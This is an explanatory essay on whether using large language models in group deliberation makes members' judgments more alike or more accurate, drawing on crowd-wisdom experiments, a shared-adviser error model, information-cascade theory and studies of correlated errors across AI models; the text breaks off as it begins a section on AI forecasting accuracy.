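# Does AI in group deliberation homogenize judgment or improve it?

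## What do groups gain by deliberating, and where does AI enter?

Group deliberation is the exchange of reasons and information among people before they decide something together or each give a final judgment. Juries, medical teams, hiring panels and citizens' assemblies deliberate in the hope of judging better than any member would alone. In recent years, people have also started using large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to read and write language, when they deliberate. They ask an LLM for advice before a meeting, let it word their messages, and have it summarize, chair or write up the discussion. Researchers have begun to test how this affects the group's judgment, and in particular whether it improves members' judgments or only makes them more alike.

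Suppose, for example, that a three-person hiring panel must choose one of three candidates for a post. Each panelist reads the applications and rates every candidate's likely performance from 0 to 100. If the panel then uses an LLM, three things about the panel's judgments can change.

Accuracy is how close the judgments come to the truth, which here is how well the candidates would actually perform. A researcher can measure it for each member, for the joint decision, or for the crowd estimate, which is the average or median of the members' separate judgments. Viewpoint diversity is how far the members' judgments or positions differ, measured by their spread or by the range of distinct positions that people voice. Independence of judgment is the degree to which you can't predict one member's error from another's. If all three panelists relied on the same glowing reference letter, for example,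 learning that one overrated the candidate gives you good reason to suspect that the other two did as well.

Diversity and independence are easy to confuse. Ratings of 75, 85 and 95 for a candidate who deserves 60 are well spread, yet all three are too high. If that happens repeatedly across candidates, the panel's ratings are diverse but not very independent.

The three also don't have to move together. Suppose the LLM flags that a candidate's professional license has expired, which only one panelist had spotted, and the other two lower their ratings. Accuracy rises and diversity falls, but the lost disagreement is no cause for concern. Suppose instead that the LLM produces a fluent argument for a weak candidate and all three panelists believe it. The spread of ratings shrinks just as much, but accuracy falls, and errors that used to have separate causes now share one. An LLM's argument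 for an eccentric choice might even widen the spread while making the decision worse. A narrower range of views is therefore not harmful in itself, and AI may not have caused it. Homogenization here means a fall in viewpoint diversity beyond what the same group would show without AI.

### Why groups beat their members, and why they often fail to

Groups can outdo individuals in two ways, and the simpler one needs no conversation. When people's estimates are independent and fall symmetrically around the right answer, their errors cancel in the average. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains this with the standard example, a contest at a country fair to guess the weight of an ox. Francis Galton wrote up the contest in 1907, and the average guess missed the true weight by less than 1%.

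Averaging guesses does not remove an error that most people share. For *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked students in São Paulo to guess three quantities, and most people guessed low. The crowd estimate was 1.8% too low for the length of a paper strip, 531 for a jar of 636 candies, and 561 for a book of 784 pages. Nobre and Fontanari also drew thousands of random subgroups from the candy guesses and found almost no relation between how diverse a subgroup was and how close it came to the truth.

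The other way is to pool information, which requires people to talk. One panelist may know that a candidate left a job after a dispute, while another knows that the employer later admitted fault. By comparing notes, they would reach a conclusion that they could not get by averaging their ratings.

Groups turn out to be rather bad at comparing notes. The standard demonstration is the hidden profile task, an experiment in which the best option can be found only if members pool facts that each holds privately. It goes back to Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. A small version for the hiring panel, with members X, Y and Z, might look like this, where each entry is one strength of a candidate:

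| Who knows it | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | c1, c2, c3 |
| Y | a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | c1, c2, c3 |
| Z | a5, a6 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | c1, c2, c3 |
| Total, once pooled | 6 strengths | 4 strengths | 3 strengths |

If every strength counts equally, A is the best candidate. But each of the three panelists sees two strengths for A, four for B and three for C, so each starts out ranking B first and A last. They would vote unanimously for B, and averaging their ratings would also favor B, because all three make the same mistake. They can discover that A is best only by sharing their private facts.

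Stasser and Titus ran their experiment as a simulated political caucus. When every member had all the facts, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, so the choice was not very hard. Groups have trouble when the facts are split among members. Stasser and Titus argued that discussion tends to be dominated by information that members already have in common and information that supports their existing preferences.

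Probability explains part of this. Suppose each panelist has a one-in-three chance of mentioning each fact they know, independently of the others. A fact that only Z knows then comes up one time in three. A fact that all three know goes unmentioned only if all three skip it, which has a probability of (2/3)³, or about 30%, so it comes up about 70% of the time. The panel therefore discusses the case for B at length, even though nobody means to slight A.

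Members also have a social reason to discuss what everybody knows. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that they rate each other as more capable when they do. People whom the group already considers capable, such as leaders and experts, have less need of that approval and bring up more of what only they know. A junior panelist who alone knows a decisive fact about A still needs the approval, and may get less of it by mentioning that fact than by repeating what everybody knows.

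*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) describes several familiar problems that make this worse. Some members let others do the work, and some are nervous about speaking, so the group never hears what only they know. Groups also settle early on an option they liked at the start. Our three panelists would discover within a minute that they all favor B, and might reasonably see no reason to continue.

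### How much people converge without any AI

People who exchange views tend to end up closer in opinion, and did so long before LLMs existed. To interpret any finding that an AI-assisted group converged, we need to know how much groups converge without AI and whether that convergence does harm.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They seated 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, twelve per session, and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student gave five successive estimates per question. For two questions the students learned nothing about one another's answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates from all previous rounds. The experimenters paid only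 for accuracy, so nobody earned anything by conforming.

When students saw none of the others' answers, the spread of their estimates barely changed. When they saw either the average or all the answers, the spread shrank sharply, but the error of the crowd estimate did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored its position from 0, when it lay outside all twelve estimates, to 6, when it lay in the middle of them, and social information lowered the groups' scores by about one point. The students also grew more confident, which is perhaps the most troubling finding, since an outsider who consulted such a group would find its members confident and in close agreement, but no more accurate as a crowd than when they started.

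Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, objects that this reading overlooks a gain in individual accuracy. If the estimates converge while their average stays equally far from the truth, individual members must on average have moved closer to the truth, because of how the measures of error and spread are related. Farrell found this improvement in a reanalysis of the Zurich data. Becker also argues, from simulations, that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the crowd estimate.

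A larger experiment by Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola did detect an improvement. They recruited 1,360 people online and had them estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories on a plate of food. Some worked in networks of 40 in which everyone had the same number of connections. Each person guessed privately, then twice saw the average guess of their connections and revised their own. The spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the average member's error also fell, by 23%, and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. In control groups, where people revised twice without seeing anyone else's answers, spread and individual error each fell by only 3% and the group mean did not improve, so revising alone cannot explain the result.

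When people move toward one another's guesses, the group's average can improve if the less accurate people move more. Say the true value is 100 and three people guess 95, 130 and 150, which average 125. If each moves halfway toward the mean of the other two, they end up at 117.5, 126.25 and 131.25, and the average is still 125. But if the person at 95 stays put while the other two make the same moves, the average drops to 117.5. Something similar happened in the experiment. People with worse first guesses made larger revisions, even after the researchers allowed for how far each person stood from their neighbors, and the networks in which this tendency was strongest improved the most.

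The gain depended on nobody having too much influence. In other networks of 40, the researchers gave one randomly chosen person far more connections than anyone else. The spread fell by nearly the same amount, 42%, but the group mean followed the central person and did not reliably improve. When that person's first guess pulled the mean toward the truth, its error fell by 43%, and when it pulled the mean away, the error rose by 19%. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) points out that talkative or persuasive members gain extra influence in informal discussion, so ordinary meetings may resemble this second arrangement more than the first. An AI that everybody consults could occupy the same central position.

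People in the Zurich and online experiments exchanged only numbers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when people can argue about their answers. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions such as "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Afterwards, everyone could revise all eight answers alone. The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete records, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial guesses. On the questions that nobody had discussed, people revising their answers alone improved the crowd estimate by less than 3%.

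Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules a group could use to combine its members' first guesses, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. The real groups did better than all seven. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked how they had reached agreement, the top-rated answer was that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. This is self-reported, and one minute leaves little time for reasoning, but it is consistent with the simple rules doing worse than the real groups.

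In Buenos Aires, deliberation made people's guesses more similar within each group but increased the differences between groups. Averaging revised guesses from people in different groups therefore produced 26% less error than averaging the same number of guesses from whole groups. If one AI model took part in every conversation, it could plausibly eliminate the differences between groups, and no one looking at a single group would notice.

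People converged in all of these experiments, but the results differ on whether convergence hurts. The experiments also differed in group size, in who could see whom, and in whether people traded numbers or arguments. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), who reanalyzed four datasets covering 2,885 people, concluded that network structure alone does not determine whether convergence hurts, because its effect depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) goes further and calls the general question of whether social influence helps or harms "ill-defined", since in its mathematical model the answer depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any general verdict on convergence, with or without AI. All of these estimation tasks also had correct answers. Lorenz and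 colleagues suspected that herding is stronger on questions without one, but they did not test this.

Another experiment shows a harm that measures of accuracy can miss. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, had 2,000 online participants play hiring managers in networks of ten. In each of 50 rounds, a manager hired from one of ten groups of candidates, distinguished only by icon color, and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Participants earned bonuses for successful hires. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw everyone's.

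When one group of candidates was better, managers who shared results found it sooner and earned 17% more. When all ten groups were equally good, sharing brought no extra reward but skewed the hiring, with a single group receiving over half of the final-round hires in more than 78% of trials. This happens because sharing ends exploration early. Managers working alone have lucky streaks with different groups, so their favorites differ and the hires stay fairly even overall. When results are shared, all ten managers treat the first lucky streak as evidence, hire from that group, and stop trying the others, so they never collect the results that would correct the impression.

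This pattern can arise without prejudice or carelessness. Gao and Bai also found it in simulated managers that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. It was even stronger in networks of agents running on the LLM GPT-4o, which gave about 80% of their hires to the same group. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the work, reports the pattern among hiring professionals too. The efficiency and the bias both come from learning from others, and which one results depends on whether the options really differ. When they don't, the managers' earnings would not reveal the bias, even though it would be obvious to the candidates nobody hired.

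### The roles AI takes

AI can enter a group's deliberation at several points. Here they run from the most private to the most public:

1. Adviser to one member. A panelist describes the candidates to an LLM before the meeting and asks which is strongest. The others see only the opinion that the panelist then brings. When many members of a group consult the same model, it becomes a shared adviser.
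2. Writer of suggested messages. The LLM proposes an idea or a wording, and the member decides whether to send it. Researchers have tried this in arguments over divisive topics, with suggestions meant to make the other side feel understood.
3. Summarizer. The LLM condenses what people have said so far, and everyone reads the same summary.
4. Facilitator. The LLM manages the discussion as it happens, for example by summarizing or by drawing out quiet members. It has to judge when to speak and to whom, as well as what to say.
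5. Mediator. The LLM turns the members' separate opinions into a common statement. The Habermas Machine, a system that drafts and redrafts such statements on social and political issues, is an example.

The order reflects how visible each use of AI is, not how much it influences the group. Everyone can see a mediator's draft and object to it. But three panelists who privately ask the same model the same question may arrive with the same opinion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

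Alsobay and colleagues also distinguish between interventions in the process of a discussion (keeping time, managing who speaks, helping the group put its points together) and interventions in its content, such as recommending an option. An adviser intervenes in content. A facilitator is supposed to intervene only in process, but in practice it is hard to do that without affecting content. For example, a summary of the hiring panel's discussion that gives each of B's four strengths a sentence but lumps A's together as "other considerations" has influenced the content, even if its author didn't mean to.

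For each of these roles, the fair comparison is the same group without AI. Comparing members' views before and after an AI-assisted discussion doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of discussion. In Becker's evenly connected networks, the spread of views fell by 43% without AI. Had the groups used AI, a before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole drop to it. Comparing the group with people who never talked may instead credit AI with benefits that came from the discussion. Because a group can't have the same first discussion both with and without AI, researchers randomly assign similar groups to one condition or the other.

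Comparing AI with other kinds of help also shows whether any assistance would have had the same effect. Alsobay and colleagues did this with 281 groups of five, who worked on a hidden profile task about where to hold a sporting event. Seventy groups had no help, 71 saw a single message urging everyone to share what they knew, 70 had a human facilitator and 70 had an LLM facilitator. If the experiment had compared only the LLM groups with the unassisted ones, a difference might have come from having any facilitator at all. The other two conditions let the researchers test what the LLM added beyond a written reminder or an untrained human facilitator.

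## How can one adviser help every member and still hurt the group?

In the Zurich experiment, the students' estimates moved closer to the truth on average, but the crowd estimate did not reliably improve. A little algebra shows how both can happen, and how an AI that makes every member of a group more accurate can make their combined judgment worse.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The squared error of a crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their judgments. Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. If θ is the true value, x₁ to xₙ are the judgments and c is their average, then

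(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²

The three panelists rated a candidate 75, 85 and 95 when the candidate deserved 60. Their average is 85, which is 25 too high, so the crowd's squared error is 625. Their individual errors are 15, 25 and 35, and the squares of those errors average 691.7. Subtracting the variance of the ratings, 66.7, gives the crowd's squared error of 625.

The theorem holds for any set of numbers. Each panelist's error is the gap between their rating and the average, plus the gap between the average and the truth. When you square that sum and average it over the panel, the cross term is zero because the ratings' gaps from their average add up to zero.

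Page applies the theorem to Galton's ox. The average squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0 and their variance was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6. A typical guess was about 54 pounds off, while the average of all the guesses was less than a pound off.

This doesn't imply that adding diversity lowers the crowd's error, because you generally can't change the variance without changing individual error, as Nobre and Fontanari and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) both point out. If the most enthusiastic panelist had said 98 instead of 95, the variance would have risen from 66.7 to 88.7, but the crowd's squared error would also have risen, from 625 to 676. In a two-person example from *Fatal errors*, diversity more than triples and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold. The paper criticizes Page for telling students in a lecture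 that a large collective error requires low diversity, though it also quotes a book in which Page warns against simply picking the most diverse team.

*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects instead that the theorem is a tautology and depends on squaring the errors. If the panel's penalty were the square root of each error, the average rating of 85 would have a penalty of 5 points, while a panelist picked at random would have a penalty of 4.93 on average, so averaging would be slightly worse than picking a panelist at random.

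The theorem therefore can't show that diversity causes accuracy, but it can still help account for changes in a crowd's error. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) describes how using shared information can improve a crowd's judgment if it reduces people's errors more than their differences, and worsen it if the reverse is true.

Professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast companies' earnings on the platform Estimize. Xing Huang and Zhi Da found that users who looked at more public information made better individual forecasts but a worse consensus, because they put less weight on what they knew privately. WashU Olin's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports that the consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates, and that it was more accurate when users knew less about those estimates.

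### A model of a shared adviser

Suppose that N people each estimate some quantity. Their errors have a common part b, the group's bias, and a separate part for each person that is independent of everyone else's and has variance s². A member's expected squared error is b² + s². Averaging cancels most of the separate parts but none of the bias, so the expected squared error of the crowd estimate is

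C = b² + s²/N

Everybody now consults the same AI. Its errors average zero over many questions, have variance t², and are unrelated to the members' own. Each member gives the advice a weight w, meaning that they move that fraction of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. This shrinks their original error to (1 − w) of its size, but adds w times the AI's error. The added error is identical for everyone, so averaging does nothing to reduce it, and the crowd's error becomes

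(1 − w)²C + w²t²

Advice helps the crowd if this is less than C. Rearranging gives the condition

t² < C(2 − w)/w

The condition for an individual is the same, with b² + s² in place of C. Since b² + s² can be far larger than C, an adviser can easily be good enough for each member but not for the group.

For example, let b = 2, s = 10, N = 100 and w = 0.5. Before the advice, a member's expected squared error is 104 and the crowd's is 5. If the AI has t = 5, its squared error is 25, which is much lower than a member's but much higher than the crowd's. The members' error falls from 104 to 32.25, while the crowd's rises from 5 to 7.5. If the AI has t = 3, the members' error falls to 28.25 and the crowd's falls to 3.5. At this weight, every AI with t between about 3.9 and 17.7 helps each member and hurts the crowd.

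The variance of the members' separate errors drops from 100 to 25 in both cases. A researcher who measured only the spread of opinion would see the same homogenization whether the AI had improved the group's judgment or damaged it. The theorem explains the difference, because the expected variance within the group falls by 74.25 in both cases, while individual error falls by less than that with the worse adviser (71.75) and by more with the better one (75.75).

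How much should members trust an adviser with t = 5? The answer depends on whose error they want to reduce:

| Weight on the advice | Member's squared error | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 5 |
| 0.17 (best for the crowd) | 72.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 32.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.81 (best for each member) | 20.2 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

Someone who wants to be as accurate as possible should rely heavily on the AI, but if all 100 people do so, the crowd's error more than triples. Any weight above one third on the AI's advice makes the crowd less accurate. This can happen even though each member is using the advice sensibly to improve their own accuracy and could check their record and confirm that the AI had helped.

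A panel of three gains much less from averaging individual estimates than a large crowd does, so it has less to lose when its members share an adviser. With the same bias and variance, the panel's crowd error is 37.3 without advice, and the adviser with t = 5 cuts it to 15.6 at a weight of 0.5. The same advice reduces error in groups of up to 23 people and increases it in larger ones. I therefore expect a shared adviser to be a bigger problem for a large forecasting crowd than for a hiring panel, as long as the panel's decision stands alone.

 

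The group does worse because its members share one adviser, not because the adviser is bad. If each of the 100 members consulted a separate AI with t = 5 and independent errors, their individual error would still fall to 32.25, and the crowd's error would also fall, from 5 to about 1.3. Different AI models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so a mix of models would achieve only part of that gain. Atwell and Twyman found that variety among advisers can arise without anyone arranging it. In two experiments, they let people choose among several decision aids, such as pieces of relevant information, while 947 people predicted inflation and 1,198 played an estimation game. Crowds that chose their own aids were more accurate than crowds with randomly assigned ones. They did better because different aids led to different errors, not because most people picked the best aid.

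Two changes to the assumptions matter most. The first is that the AI might share the members' bias, perhaps because it learned from text by people who make the same mistake. Its advice then no longer dilutes the bias, and the crowd's error after advice is b² + (1 − w)²s²/N + w²t². The adviser with t = 3, which had cut the crowd's error to 3.5, now raises it from 5 to 6.5. Individual error still falls, from 104 to 31.25, so the members would have little reason to suspect a problem. Even an AI with no random error could not bring the crowd's error below 4, the square of the bias.

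The AI might also be far more accurate than the crowd. With t = 1 and no bias, the best weight on the AI is 0.99 for each member and 0.83 for the crowd, and the conflict almost disappears. If members choose 0.99, the crowd's error falls from 5 to about 1, close to its minimum error of 0.83. Homogenization is then nearly total and the group is much better off, although almost all of its remaining error comes from the AI.

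The model also assumes that everyone gives the advice the same weight. In Becker's networks, people with worse first guesses revised them more. If people responded to AI advice in the same way, the group would do better than the model predicts.

### How many independent judgments are left

When several people make mistakes on the same questions and in the same direction, their errors are correlated, and adding more of them to a crowd helps less. If the average correlation between their errors is r, the effective number of independent judgments is

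N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1965 work by Kish. If each error has variance v, the average of N errors with pairwise correlation r has variance v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, while the average of M independent errors has variance v/M. The formula gives the M that makes these two variances equal.

With a correlation of r = 0.2, 100 people count as only 4.8 independent judges, and a million would count as just under five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges that this effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many judges join. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

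In the worked example with t = 5 and w = 0.5, the correlation between members' errors after advice is 0.2. Each member's error has variance 31.25, of which 6.25 comes from the AI and is shared by everyone. The group of 100 therefore has an effective size of about five, though each of those five is much more accurate than an original member. With t = 3, the effective size also falls, to about 11, yet the crowd improves. A low effective size, like a narrow spread, therefore doesn't prove harm. The formula also ignores constant bias, which can make the crowd's estimate badly wrong even when members' other errors are independent.

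According to *Odds Law* (2026), a large group's majority vote will almost certainly be right if shared influences never push its members below even odds of voting correctly. In situations where they do, the group gets the answer wrong however many people vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. With an underlying correlation of 0.2, they were all wrong on about one in 2,000.

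People who learn the same method don't necessarily make correlated errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzed the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Forecasters with the same randomly assigned training shared no more errors than those with different training. But pairs on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so this is only an association. Still, the results suggest that an AI that teaches people how to reason about a question might reduce their independence less than one that gives them all an answer.

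### When competitors share an adviser

Members of a panel want the same decision to go well, but competitors don't share that goal. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied competitors that rely on the same algorithm, a situation they call algorithmic monoculture. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm uses either its own human evaluator's ranking or an algorithm's ranking, and hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

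They prove that, under two conditions, there is always some such algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though both would make better hires on average if they both kept their human evaluators. One condition is that a second opinion is valuable. If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the runner-up on a single list. If the second firm has a separate ranking, it can often hire its own first choice. The condition requires that, when the two rankings disagree about who is best, this first choice is better on average than the runner-up on the second firm's own ranking.

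The other condition is that the second firm does better when the first uses a less accurate ranking, because better people then remain in the pool. A firm that switches to the algorithm therefore hurts its rival, but has no reason to take that harm into account.

The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, monoculture lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing a ranking also doesn't always cause harm. Under one standard model of ranking errors, it makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate independent one.

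Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) find that when firms choose their advice selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. They consider this reassuring, although half is still a large loss. The guarantee requires each source of advice to be more likely right than wrong about which of two candidates is better. It weakens as advice becomes systematically biased, and it disappears if there is no limit on the bias.

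### Discounting agreement that comes from one model

The models so far leave out people's ability to correct for shared advice. If you know that your colleagues all asked the same AI, you can treat their agreement as one opinion instead of many. In *AI in Information Cascades*, Yiqun Wang (2026) works out what happens when everyone reasons this way.

An information cascade starts when people act in turn and can see what earlier people did, but not why. Suppose financial analysts each have a private signal about a stock that is right 70% of the time. If the first two recommend buying, an observer should be about 84.5% confident that the stock is good. A third analyst with a bad signal should still recommend buying, because one bad signal can't outweigh two good ones. From then on everyone recommends buying regardless of their own signal, so later recommendations add no new information.

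In Wang's version, each analyst uses AI with some probability. All AI users see the same AI signal, while the others have independent signals. Nobody knows who used AI, but everyone knows how common it is. The shared signal has two opposing effects. AI users repeat it, which makes long runs of agreement more likely (Wang calls this echo-herding). Rational observers know this, so they give such runs less weight and rely more on their own signals (echo-discount).

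Which effect is larger depends on the AI's accuracy and on how many people use it. When the AI is less accurate than the independent signals, a small share of AI users can make wrong cascades rarer, because their presence makes others slower to trust a run. Once more than half of the analysts use AI, wrong cascades become more common than without it. The benefit of limited use also depends on what analysts do when they are exactly undecided. It appears if they flip a coin, but if they follow their own signal, any amount of AI use makes wrong cascades more common.

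When the AI is more than 84.5% accurate, an AI user eventually contradicts a run that the AI disagrees with, and everyone can infer the AI's signal. That signal is strong enough that the group follows it, so the group ends up wrong exactly as often as the AI. Between 70% and 84.5% accuracy, improving the AI can make the group more likely to be wrong. With 10% of analysts using AI, Wang finds points at which a slight gain in the AI's accuracy raises the chance of a wrong cascade by about 3 or 4 percentage points, and accuracy must rise by another 4 or 5 points to reverse the increase.

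Discounting therefore keeps observers from being overconfident, but it can't recover private knowledge that people never acted on. It also requires observers to know how widely others use AI, which members of a real group may not know. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Zhuoran Lu, Xinru Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate what happens to an observer who doesn't discount. In their model, users judge in turn whether a news story is true, and all see the same AI prediction. If the AI is right 85% of the time and users' own impressions are right 70% of the time, rational users copy the AI from the start. Someone who sees ten of them agree and treats their judgments as independent would put the odds that they are right at about 4,800 to 1. The correct odds are under 6 to 1, the same as if the observer had seen only the AI's prediction.

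Real people don't copy the AI so readily. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people judging news stories. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, so fully rational users would have followed the AI every time. The average participant gave the AI's prediction about half the weight of their own impression, though a minority trusted it more than themselves.

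Under the shared-adviser model, such reluctance can protect a crowd by keeping its members' private knowledge in use. But these participants had little private knowledge, and they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI.

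## Do people who consult AI end up making the same mistakes?

The shared-adviser model assumes that everyone consults the same AI and adopts part of its error. In practice, people might use different models or ignore advice that looks wrong. AI makes a crowd estimate worse only if the models people use make similar mistakes, people adopt those mistakes, and the harm outweighs any accuracy the advice adds. Researchers have evidence on each condition, but most of it comes from separate experiments on different tasks.

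### Different models make many of the same mistakes

A group whose members consult different models would be fairly safe from shared mistakes if the models' errors were unrelated. Spiro (2026) tested this in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus that had resolved by the end of 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability of "yes" for every question. A model's error is this probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlation between two models' errors was 0.77 on average. By the formula for the effective number of independent judgments, the three models together are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

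Some of the questions resolved as early as 2019, so the models may have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were nearly certain and correct. Without these questions, the correlation rose only slightly, to 0.78.

Part of the 0.77 correlation, however, comes from luck in how events turn out. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two unbiased forecasters give independent estimates that scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Whether or not the event happens, both will be off by about 50 points in the same direction, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research and not from people answering these questions, so we can't use it to work out how much of the 0.77 is specific to LLMs.

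Luck can explain only part of the correlation between the models' errors. Metaculus's community forecast, which combines its users' predictions, had a mean squared error of 0.084 on these questions, while the models' errors were between 0.161 and 0.183. Since the community avoided about half of the models' error, luck can account for at most the other half, which by itself would produce a correlation of only about 0.5. The models must therefore have shared some errors that better forecasters avoided. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation doesn't capture this shared bias.

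These three models are now old and were asked for a bare number without any reasoning, but newer and stronger models still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers to a prompt, a task where luck matters less. Each model chose correctly in 91% to 93% of 400 cases, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Among six leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 across companies, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

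Better models may even share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Every pair did so more often than chance would predict on one large set of test results, as did 97.5% of pairs on another. Agreement was strongest between accurate models. This may be because strong models mostly miss questions that have a tempting wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) fits this explanation. When some of its 15 models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

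Newer models resemble one another in forecasting too. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic tested five models on 113 questions about world events to see how much a second model adds to the first. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then searched for the best combination of five forecasts, scored on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because other models could largely replace it. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. With so few questions, the ranking is more reliable than the exact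 numbers.

People who all ask the same model are likely to share its errors, even when its answers differ from one conversation to the next. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested 15 small models, each of which estimated 529 quantities hundreds of times. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers to each question had no error in common. Thirty colleagues who each consulted such a model could therefore get 30 different numbers whose average was barely more accurate than a single answer. Using different models helped only partly, because the errors of two different models still had a correlation of 0.59.

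### Models also suggest similar ideas

Many questions that groups discuss have no correct answer, so there is no error to measure. Models can still limit what a group considers if they all propose the same things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The requests were based on what people had asked a chatbot. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with a score near 1 for answers that mean nearly the same thing. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

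When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the largest group of answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarity scores lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally very low. But two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they will look similar even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, a level the original paper treated as a sign of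 convergence. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format explain some of their similarity but not all of it.

Neither paper asked people to answer the same requests, so both lack the most important comparison. Many people would probably also compare time to a river. The critique does confirm that the models' answers were highly concentrated. In a new sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river. The rest were spread over many other images, such as a sculptor or a pickpocket, with no second large group. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so a group that wants different ideas from AI may be able to get some by changing its prompts.

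### AI forecasts have become much more accurate

Relying on the same AI does less damage when the AI makes fewer errors. The models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* were far less accurate than the Metaculus community, so Metaculus forecasters had good reason not to follow them. Specialized AI systems have since closed most of that gap.

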